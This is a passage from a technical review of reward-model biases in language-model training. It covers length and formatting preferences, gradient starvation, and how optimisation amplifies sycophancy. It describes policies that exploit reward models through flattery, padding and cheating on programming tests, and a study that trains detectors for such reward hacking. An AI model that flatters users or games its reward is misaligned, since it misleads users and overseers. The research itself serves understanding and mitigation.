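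A reward model can also fail in this category either because it prefers polish or because it doesn't notice that an answer addresses the wrong instruction. Two answers to different instructions may be far apart in the model's internal representations, and NormBT gives such pairs less weight during training. Many of the distant pairs in RewardBench contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, a difference that a reward model should learn, so a large distance is not in itself a sign of a shortcut.

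The main tests of NormBT did not measure length bias or sycophancy separately. In one, reward models picked the best of up to 402 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a larger reward model rated the picks. Models trained with NormBT got higher ratings for their picks than models trained with the usual loss. But the larger model had itself been trained on Unified-Feedback, so it may have shared any preference for long answers in that dataset's labels.

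*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) links internal vectors to answer length more directly. It attributes the failure of Bradley-Terry reward models on unfamiliar inputs mainly to excessive variation in the magnitudes of their internal vectors. Hong and colleagues report that when they trained a policy with a reward model regularised to counter this, the policy's answers became 40% shorter and won 7% more comparisons. The shorter answers are consistent with a weaker length bias in the reward model, though the policy's behaviour also depends on its own training.

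### When one feature slows the learning of another

An easy feature can also slow the learning of a harder one by reducing the prediction error. Once the easy feature is enough for the model to score the chosen answer well above the rejected one, $1 - \sigma(g)$ is small and the pair contributes little gradient for learning other features. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*.

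They proved it for a small classifier in which every member of a class has one telltale feature and only some members have another. Both features occur in that class alone, so either is enough to identify it. Suppose the second feature appears in a tenth of the class, and training stops when the network is at least 99.99% confident about every member. An example with only the second feature then gets a confidence of at most 72%. In a photo experiment, they brightened the dogs and darkened the cats. The network classified altered test pictures perfectly but got only 43.2% of the original ones right, although whiskers and ears had been visible throughout training.

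*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the analysis to features of different strengths, using a linear approximation of a neural network and a penalty on large weights. When two features are coupled, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The paper illustrates this with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that has learned to follow the arrows can predict the best moves without learning chess, even though every page shows how to play. If the arrows are always there, ignoring the rest does no harm and may even prevent overfitting.

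The amount of starvation in a reward model can be estimated from how often an easy cue is right. Suppose the cue is right in a share $p$ of pairs, and the model has learned to give the answer it favors the optimal reward lead $g$, so that $\sigma(g) = p$. The average prediction error is then $p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$, compared with 0.5 before training. If correctness is independent of the cue given which answer was chosen, the initial gradient for learning correctness shrinks by the same proportion.

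| How often the easy cue is right | Remaining pressure to learn correctness |
|---|---|
| 60% | 96% |
| 65% | 91% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4% |

A length cue that is right 60% of the time would hardly slow the learning of correctness. In the worked example, the model learns correctness slowly because the differences in correctness are small, and starvation adds almost nothing to the delay. A cue as reliable as the added brightness would cause more starvation. Starvation would also be worse if the correct answer were usually the longer one, because the model could then use length to rank most of the pairs from which it could learn correctness.

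Training on single answers doesn't avoid the problem if the loss is logistic, since that loss has the same kind of prediction error. Both papers on starvation studied ordinary classifiers. With squared error, however, a linearised network trained to predict numbers such as ratings learns the main independent directions in the data separately, so progress on one does not slow the others. It would still learn large features faster.

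### Whether training lasts long enough

In the worked example, more training removes the advantage of length completely. Whether this happens in practice depends partly on how long developers train. Xie and colleagues trained on their 80,000 pairs once, in batches of 256, or about 313 updates. We can't compare this directly with the 120 steps that correctness needed to overtake length, because the learning rates differ and a pretrained model doesn't start from two weights set to zero. But a single pass leaves little time for small features to catch up, and training in these experiments may well have stopped while the models' scores still depended too much on the features they learned first.

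Longer training would not necessarily correct this. Many training programs penalise large weights, and the penalty falls most heavily on small features because they need larger weights. In the example, correctness needs a weight of 7.3 and length only 0.14, so the squared weight is nearly 3,000 times larger for correctness. With more passes through noisy preference labels, the network may also memorise individual pairs.

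The example is also linear, and in linear models a feature's size mainly affects how fast the model learns it. The nonlinear networks that Hermann and colleagues studied still relied too much on large features after training, so some of length's early advantage could remain in a reward model even after training finishes.

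## Do reward models favour length, formatting and flattery?

If reward-model training stops while the scores still depend mainly on large surface features, the finished models should favour those features. Researchers look for this by correlating a property of answers with the scores those answers receive, or by changing the property in an answer and scoring it again. They find preferences for length, formatting and agreement, but these vary widely between models, and some newer reward models penalise long answers.

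### Length

Singhal trained reward models on three datasets: human judgements of WebGPT's answers, technical answers from Stack Exchange ranked by upvotes, and the machine-generated RLCD pairs. To measure length bias, Singhal sampled eight answers to each prompt and correlated their lengths with their rewards. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Dataset | Pairs where the longer answer was chosen | Correlation of length and reward | Average answer before and after reinforcement learning, in tokens | Share of the reward gain not due to length |
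|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) and compared the rewards within each band before and after reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers rather than from higher-scoring answers of the same length. Stack Exchange may look better partly because its answers were already close to the length limit.

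WebGPT's labels favoured length least, yet its reward model had the strongest correlation, perhaps because such noisy labels left it little else to learn.

Singhal also followed individual pairs through several passes of training. On most pairs, the model kept scoring the two answers almost equally. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the judges had chosen the shorter one. We would expect this if models learn large features first.

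The experiment with a reward based purely on length is hard to interpret. On WebGPT, the policy trained with this reward beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. Its answers averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons, so the gains can't come from length alone. Singhal suggests that the penalty for moving away from the starting model steered the policy towards more descriptive text. The judges were also language models, which may have had their own length bias.

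Newer reward models have much weaker correlations. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on 64 sampled answers per prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correlation was 0.17 for an older model based on DeBERTa and between −0.06 and 0.13 for four recent models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 0.30 for the older model and within 0.03 of zero for all the recent ones. The comparison with Singhal's results is rough because the prompts and the model that wrote the answers differ, but the drop is large.

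These figures come from comparing answers to the same prompt. When the researchers pooled the answers to all AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.32. The pooled figure also reflects differences between prompts, because some prompts may get both longer answers and higher scores. A policy can't exploit those differences because it has no control over which prompts it gets.

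*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same five models by deliberately varying answer length. Each GSM8K problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model unaffected by length should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with and without the padding.

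The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the unpadded answers but usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one, so it was responding to length rather than correctness. Padding a correct answer made several of the recent models more likely to score the wrong answer higher. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

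A reward model can penalise heavy padding and still have a near-zero correlation between length and reward on ordinary samples. Few sampled answers are likely to be nearly three times as long as an equally good alternative, and sampled answers differ in content as well as length.

The content of the extra words also matters. In another test, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, even though the answers were longer.

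Part of the link between length and reward is legitimate, so a correlation of exactly zero is the wrong target. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Hu and others finding that reward rises with length when the additional words are informative, as well as evidence that the relation flattens beyond about 100 tokens. In a study by Bu and others, two methods of removing length bias made reward models worse at predicting human preferences overall. On prompts where the judges favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

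### Why a correlation does not prove reliance

A reward model that ignores length can still give long answers higher scores. Suppose it rewards only correct facts, and the longer answers in a test set contain more of them. Length and reward will be correlated, even though adding empty words would not raise the score. Conversely, if the longer answers contain more mistakes, a real preference for length may not show up in the correlation.

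To measure reliance, we need to know how the score would change if only the property changed. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define this as the average effect

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big]
$$

where $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of the same answer with and without the property. Usually only one version exists, so they ask GPT-4o to write the other. GPT-4o tends to make unrequested changes as well, such as correcting typos, which can affect the score. Their solution is to rewrite twice:

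1. GPT-4o rewrites an answer that has the property so that it no longer does, changing nothing else.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the result to restore the property.
3. The program subtracts the reward of the first rewrite from the reward of the second, and ignores the original.

For answers that start without the property, the rewrites go in the opposite order. In both cases, GPT-4o has rewritten both of the texts being compared, so its habitual corrections should cancel out.

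Reber and colleagues tested the method on a property that shouldn't matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to remove the opening vowel, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. The double-rewrite method compares the two rewrites, so it correctly gave an effect of zero. Across the whole set, its estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the simpler estimates became increasingly wrong.

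On well-known reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller length effects than a simple comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such simple comparisons. That is too strong as a general conclusion, because Fein and colleagues found length effects in all five of their models when they held correctness fixed. Still, the double-rewrite result is a good reason not to treat Singhal's correlations as a measure of how much reward models rely on length.

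The method assumes that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to that of the property. Length can easily violate the first assumption, because lengthening an answer may add facts and shortening it may remove them. The estimate then combines the effect of length with that of information. Different instructions to the rewriter would also give different estimates, since "longer" could mean more repetition or more detail. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective test of a good rewrite, so someone has to read the rewrites and judge them.

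An average can also hide opposite effects. If a model rewards extra length in essays and penalises it in short factual answers, the average effect of length may be close to zero.

Rewrites are still a useful check on explanations that merely sound plausible. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another. They then added the supposedly rewarded behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35% to 38% of the explanations passed both tests, with the score rising after the addition and falling after the removal. Poor rewrites, rather than wrong explanations, may have caused some of the failures.

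### Bold text, lists, emojis and links

Formatting is easier to test than length because one can often remove it without changing the words. To study format bias, Zhang and colleagues collected answers that contained a given pattern and removed it, making 200 pairs for each pattern. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half. A model with no preference would score about 50.

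| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| FsfairX, Bradley-Terry | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias, Bradley-Terry | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |
| ArmoRM, separate scores for several qualities | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| Skywork-Critic, generates its verdict as text | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
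| Zephyr, implicit reward from DPO | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 58.0 |

Most of the models strongly favoured bold text, but they disagreed about emojis. FsfairX preferred the version without emojis in 85% of pairs. This matches its training data, where emojis were slightly more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX fine-tuned on data meant to remove several biases, favoured bold text less than FsfairX did but favoured lists more. Both are Bradley-Terry models, so a different loss can't explain this change.

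These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong it is. A model that always added 0.01 points for bold text would score 100%, even though such a small bonus would rarely outweigh a difference in content. A score of 50% is also not always ideal, since a list can make instructions easier to follow and a link can be useful.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a small amount of data can create a bias. They started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and removed every example that contained lists or bold text. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had a list or bold text and the rejected answer was the same text without that formatting, and trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on the mixture.

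| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for lists | Preference for bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

Adding at most about 100 pairs raised the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%, and adding about 500 raised the preference for bold text to 88%. The two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, so the model could lower its loss on those pairs only by rewarding the formatting, which helps to explain the increases. Ordinary pairs with lists differ in many other ways, so they would probably have a weaker effect. The researchers made the test pairs the same way as the added pairs, which may have made the bias look larger than it would on natural answers.

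A reward model trained on preference data without any bold text still favoured bold text in 57.5% of 200 pairs, which is only about two standard errors above chance. If this preference is real, it must come from something other than the preference data, perhaps the language model on which the reward model was built.

A preference for formatting does the most harm when it outweighs correctness. RM-Bench, the benchmark that contains the Schrödinger's cat example, tests this by varying the style of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer has the more favourable style in easy comparisons, the styles match in normal ones, and the incorrect answer is longer or better formatted in hard ones. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the top-ranked model in the benchmark's published results was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, where guessing gives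 50%. Those results predate the recent models that Fein and colleagues tested.

If the model ignored style, the three figures would be about the same. Its 74.7% with matched styles shows that it had learned something about correctness, and style did not completely suppress this. But its preference for style was large enough to reverse many of its judgements, which is not visible in the average of 70.1%.

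### What human voters reward

Reward models might favour formatting because people do. Compar:IA, a website run by the French government, shows users answers from two anonymous language models and asks them to vote for the better one. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 of these votes, covering 116 models. The study fitted a Bradley-Terry model that gives each language model a rating and adds a term for each difference in presentation. This separates a preference for bold text from a preference for the models that use it.

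The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a property than its rival.

| Property | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

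These effects are modest. An 11% rise in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 52.6%. The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have more bold text, headers and lists, so the estimate for each property tested alone includes some of the effect of the others. Length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds. A varied vocabulary, which none of the reward-model audits above examined, was associated with 16.8% higher odds.

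None of this proves that voters reward formatting for its own sake. Even when the same model writes both a plain answer and one with bold text, the second may be better organised or more complete. If formatting were only a distraction, correcting for it should make the ranking of models agree better with independent tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the correction improved agreement. The link between bold text and votes was weaker in conversations with several turns, but the length of the conversation may not be the reason, because users decide whether to continue.

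The modest effects found among voters and the reward models' preferences of 90% or more are on different scales. To compare them properly, people and reward models must judge the same counterfactual pairs, as they did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit of five biases.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer human judges preferred, and that a reward model sometimes scored sycophantic answers above truthful ones. Fein and colleagues report that sycophancy persists in current reward models. They reduced length bias by removing a single direction from a model's internal vectors, but they class sycophancy among the biases that resist this kind of correction.

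It is difficult to make counterfactual pairs for sycophancy. Bold text can be removed without changing what an answer claims, but an answer that agrees with a false belief can't be made to disagree without also becoming more accurate. One way round this is to leave the answers alone and change the prompt. Let $x$ be a question, $x'$ the same question with the user's mistaken opinion added, $a$ the answer that matches the opinion and $b$ the correct answer. The bonus for agreement is then

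$$
\big[r(x', a) - r(x', b)\big] - \big[r(x, a) - r(x, b)\big]
$$

Suppose a user asks which country grew the most rice in 2020, and the reward model scores "India" three points below "China". If the user adds that it was probably India and the gap shrinks to one point, agreeing with the user is worth two points. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, so a test of accuracy alone would miss the bias. This measure works best for factual questions, because on matters of taste a good answer should often take the user's opinion into account.

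Length bias and sycophancy may be related inside a reward model. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to find answers that a reward model overvalues, and a detector to recognise such answers from the reward model's internal vectors. Detectors trained on sycophantic answers worked fairly well on needlessly long ones, and vice versa, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Transfer to or from a third type of exploit, cheating on programming tests, was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62.

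Lamparth and colleagues describe the sycophancy and length exploits as occupying nearly identical regions of the reward model's internal space. But transfer only requires both exploits to fall on the same side of the detector's learned boundary, which they could do without being that close. The detector may also have learned general signs of an over-optimised policy, which would appear in both cases.

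The result also doesn't mean that flattering answers are usually long. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had blamed the poster in every case. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the post. On such prompts, a reward model that favoured length would slightly discourage sycophancy.

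### No matched control for the loss

None of these audits compared a Bradley-Terry reward model with one trained on the same answers and judgements using a non-contrastive loss, so none can show that the loss caused a bias. Singhal used the Bradley-Terry loss throughout. The models in RM-Bench and in the studies by Fein, Reber and Lamparth and their colleagues came from different developers and had different training data. Zhang and colleagues included several kinds of preference model, but these also differed in their data, so we can't attribute ArmoRM's lack of list bias to its design. Beigi and colleagues had no such control either, and the Compar:IA study concerns people, not reward models.

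Zhang and colleagues' experiment with added pairs comes closest to isolating a cause. They changed the data but kept the base model and the loss the same, and the bias changed. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on single answers, labelled good or bad, would have picked up less bias from the same examples.

Two findings that Lamparth and colleagues cite suggest that similar behaviour can arise without contrastive training. In one, language models wrote longer answers when the reward came from a checklist of what an answer should contain rather than from a model trained on preferences. In the other, ordinary fine-tuning on warm, friendly conversations made five language models about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. Both findings concern policies, so they don't show what a reward model would learn from a different loss.

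## Do reward models exaggerate the biases in their training data?

A reward model may favour lists only because the judges who labelled its training data did. If it favours lists more than those labels warrant, which is called amplification, the loss may be a cause. Measuring amplification requires comparing a property's weight in the labels with its weight in the trained model. Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to reporting both, and they also asked people about the same answers.

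### Five properties, judged by people and by models

The study covers length, structure (mostly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. GPT-4o answered every query and then turned each answer into a counterfactual pair using the RATE method's double rewriting. The two versions should differ only in the property being tested, but they don't always. In the paper's example of vagueness, the specific answer is prose and the vague one is a bulleted list, so some of the vagueness pairs may also have tested structure.

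Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies, supplied the judges for four of the properties. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the vagueness queries were about language-processing research. They then gave the pairs to four reward models trained on Skywork data, and to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as judges.

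Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the property. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which a model's choice conflicts with the human majority. The table gives both percentages for the reward models. The last column shows how much the human judges agreed, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%.

| Property | Skew, people | Skew, reward models | Miscalibration, reward models | Agreement among people |
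|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5 | 89.5 | 12.6 | 80.7 |
| Sycophancy | About 50 | Slightly below people | 40.6 | 74.1 |
| Length | 33.7 | 60.1 | At most 44 | 71.9 |
| Jargon | 20.9 | 47.5 | Over 50 | 77.3 |
| Vagueness | Far below the models | About 61 | Over 50 | 85.7 |

(The limit for length follows from the average miscalibration, which was 39.4%.)

The reward models favored structured responses exactly as often as people did, but they favored long and jargon-heavy responses far more often. They chose the jargon-heavy response in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%, and the models' choices on individual pairs bore no relation to people's. If the models and people had chosen independently at those rates, they would have disagreed on 48.5% of pairs, and they actually disagreed slightly more often than that.

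The last column makes some of these figures weaker evidence against the models. Three judges choosing at random would be unanimous a quarter of the time and so score 75%. The human judges scored no higher than this on length and sycophancy, so a miscalibration of around 40% on those properties may reflect inconsistent human judgments as much as faulty models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the properties with the verdicts. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. For length alone, it was −0.09 for people and +0.67 for the models. A correlation of 0.67 with a skew of only 60.1% suggests that the models preferred the longer version mainly when it was much longer.

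In the sample of 2,500 training pairs, structure and jargon correlated positively with the chosen answer. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation was close to that for people's choices on the test pairs, so if anything the training labels slightly favored shorter answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn subtle patterns in their data into much stronger preferences.

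### Who labelled the training data

The paper describes the chosen answers in the Skywork data as "human-chosen", but most of the labels came from other models. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) lists the source of all 81,973 pairs. The reward model ArmoRM labelled 59,539 of them (73%) and GPT-4 labelled 8,504 (10%). The remaining 13,930 count as human, but 6,709 of those are safety pairs labelled by a rule that prefers refusals for harmful prompts and helpful answers for harmless ones. People assessed the helpfulness of ordinary answers in the other 7,221 pairs (9% of the total). The reward models in the study used a later version of the data. According to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, that version omits pairs that overlapped with RewardBench, so its proportions may differ slightly.

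The reward models can therefore differ from people even when they match their own training labels. If ArmoRM favored jargon and the participants on Prolific didn't, it would look miscalibrated even if it had reproduced its labels perfectly.

The way Liu and colleagues' sources built the pairs can also strengthen a bias before training starts. For most of the ArmoRM pairs, a language model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected answers. If ArmoRM's scores follow a normal distribution and a list adds a fifth of a standard deviation, an answer with a list would beat one without a list about 56% of the time in a random pair. In a pair made of the best and worst of five, it would win about 61% of the time, because the bonus makes an answer more likely to score highest and less likely to score lowest.

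The figures for structure and jargon in the training data have a smaller problem. GPT-4o decided which answers had these properties, and its instructions identified which answer was chosen and which was rejected. If GPT-4o associates lists with good answers, this information could have influenced its borderline decisions.

### A consistent preference can be a weak one

Structured answers won 65.5% of the training pairs in which only one answer was structured, while the reward models scored the structured answer higher in 89.5% of the test pairs. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them does not by itself show amplification.

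A perfectly calibrated model would add 0.64 points for structure, by the same calculation as for the 65% cue earlier. If the answers in each test pair were otherwise equal, the skew would be 100%, even though the model would give the structured answer only a 65.5% probability of being preferred.

| Points added for structure | Skew when all else is equal | Probability that the structured answer wins |
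|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 50.2% |
| 0.64 | 100% | 65.5% |
| 2.00 | 100% | 88.1% |

Real rewrites always differ slightly in other respects. If these differences shifted the gap between the scores at random, with a standard deviation of about half a point, the calibrated model would have a skew of 89.5%, the same figure that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. The correlations have the same weakness, since they use only the model's yes-or-no preference, not the size of the gap.

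To detect amplification, one has to measure how many points the model adds and whether the labels support that many. A suitable test uses labelled pairs that the model has not trained on. Let $g$ be the first answer's lead according to the reward model, and let $\Delta f$ be 1 if only the first answer has the property, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. One then fits

$$
P(\text{first answer chosen}) = \sigma(a\,g + b\,\Delta f)
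$$

The factor $a$ corrects for a model that is too confident or too cautious in general. If $b$ is zero, the labels support the weight the model gives to the property. A negative $b$ means the model gives it too much weight, which is amplification, and a positive $b$ means it gives too little. This test is better than checking whether the model adds more than 0.64 points, because structured answers may also be better in other ways, which would account for part of the 0.64.

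Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often the models preferred each version but not by how much, so their results can't settle whether the models amplified the preference for structure. Length is a stronger candidate for amplification because the models reward it even though their labels lean against it, which a calibrated model should not do.

Even so, the overall correlation could hide a preference for longer answers in ordinary pairs. In many of the safety pairs, the chosen answer is a refusal, which is usually short. In the 8,504 pairs that GPT-4 labelled, the rejected answers look well-formed but contain errors. If longer answers tend to win in the rest of the data, a model could have learned a length bonus that those pairs justify and then applied it to the test queries, which were ordinary user questions.

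### Sources other than the loss

The sycophancy pairs fit the strong hypothesis least well. Each query contains an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and GPT-4o made one version of the answer more agreeable. People preferred the agreeable version about half the time. The reward models, which were trained with a pairwise loss to score answers, preferred it slightly less often than people did, while the three general-purpose chatbots preferred it in about 75% to 85% of pairs.

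Training with the Bradley-Terry loss evidently does not by itself make a model overvalue agreement. Contrastive training may still have contributed to the chatbots' behaviour, because developers usually train chatbots on preferences too. The chatbots also saw both answers side by side, whereas the reward models scored each answer alone.

Some of the excess may come from what the reward model's base language model learned before it saw any preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models trained on different base models with identical data and settings. Those based on Llama and those based on Gemma ended up with systematically different values, so the difference must come from the base models.

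Adding training pairs also changed the preferences considerably. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given property, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 edited pairs per property. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Property | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
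|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. But the improvement in miscalibration is clear only for jargon and vagueness. In the new pairs, the property always appears in the rejected answer, so they train the model to penalise it rather than ignore it. This did not help with structure, where the models had already matched people.

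### Judges who miss part of the answer

Labels can themselves exaggerate surface features, compared with what the judges would value if they read carefully. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes this with a small addition to the Bradley-Terry model. If $P$ is the probability that a judge picks the first answer, then

$$
\log \frac{P}{1-P} = d + a\,\Delta^*
$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the difference in value that the judge would see after full deliberation, and $a$ is how much of that difference the judge still sees with limited attention. The term $d$ is a default preference for something easy to notice, such as a familiar format.

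Suppose the second of two answers contains a subtle error that should put it three points behind, but it has better formatting, which is worth half a point. With full attention ($a = 1$), the log-odds favoring the first answer are 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and the judge picks it 92% of the time. With a tenth of the attention, they are 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the judge picks it only 45% of the time. Xing calls such a comparison "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close". The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't distinguish between the two, so a reward model trained on labels from the less attentive judge would score the two answers nearly equally.

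A format bonus that all judges share becomes part of the fitted score, and limited attention makes it count for more. If attention is the same for every pair, the score is $aR^*_i + b_i$, where $a$ is attention as a fraction of full attention, $R^*_i$ is the answer's deliberative value and $b_i$ is its format bonus. At a tenth of full attention, half a point for formatting counts as much as five points of deliberative value. The calibration test above would not detect this, because the model agrees with its labels. Detecting it would require comparing the labels with slower or better-informed judgements.

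Uneven attention can cause another error, and this one does involve the Bradley-Terry model. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have deliberative values of 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%. The last figure is higher because the flaw in C is obvious only beside B. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all three percentages. The best fit ranks B above A because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. An answer whose strengths are easy to see could gain an undeserved lead in the same way.

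Xing found larger cyclic inconsistencies than chance would produce in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. These fit the theory, though voters who apply different standards could also produce them. The equation is also a simplification, which Xing motivates with a theory of costly information but assumes rather than derives. It describes human judges, so it can explain the Skywork labels only indirectly, if ArmoRM and GPT-4 miss the same things people do or learned to from human judgements.

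### Optimising against a slightly biased score

A policy can become heavily biased even if its reward model is perfectly calibrated. When training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the ideal result is

$$
\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)}
$$

where $k$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Take a reward model that adds the justified 0.64 points for structure, and a starting policy that structures half of its answers. If structured and unstructured answers are otherwise equally good, each unit of $k$ multiplies the odds of a structured answer by 1.9.

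| Strength of optimisation, $k$ | Share of structured answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 65.5% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 96% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

Judges chose structured responses about two-thirds of the time, but a strongly optimised policy uses structure almost every time. Optimisation can cause this increase even though the reward model has not exaggerated the judges' preference.

Another way to use a reward model is to sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so among otherwise equal answers a bonus of 0.01 points has the same effect as a bonus of 2. With four samples from the same starting policy, the winner would be structured 94% of the time. Skew is therefore a poor measure of how much the reward model amplifies a bias, but it predicts fairly well how this kind of selection will settle near-ties.

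Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general result. For a behaviour that the starting policy shows in a share $p$ of its answers to a prompt, optimisation changes that share by

$$
\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}
$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{kr}$ over answers with and without the behaviour, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Sycophancy increases exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. Under weak optimisation this amounts to asking whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation a few answers with extreme scores can dominate the averages and reverse the direction.

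The formula takes the reward as given. A reward model trained on ratings of individual responses would change the policy in the same way if it assigned the same scores, so amplification at this stage is not evidence that contrastive losses exaggerate bias.

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to the labels. They consider mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds that judges prefer the endorsement. If the judges' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, an ideal reward model gives endorsements a higher average score exactly when this average is positive. The average can be negative even if judges favour the endorsement in most pairs. For example, if the endorsement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are −0.09, and the reward model will give corrections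 a slightly higher average score.

If a reward model fits its labels perfectly, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds in the labels. This gives another direct test of amplification, since a larger difference would mean that the reward model exaggerates the bias in its labels. The paper's main experiments measure only the reward models and the policies, not the labels. For each factual question with a mistaken suggestion from the user, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

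They then sampled answers from a policy and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and fell on the others.

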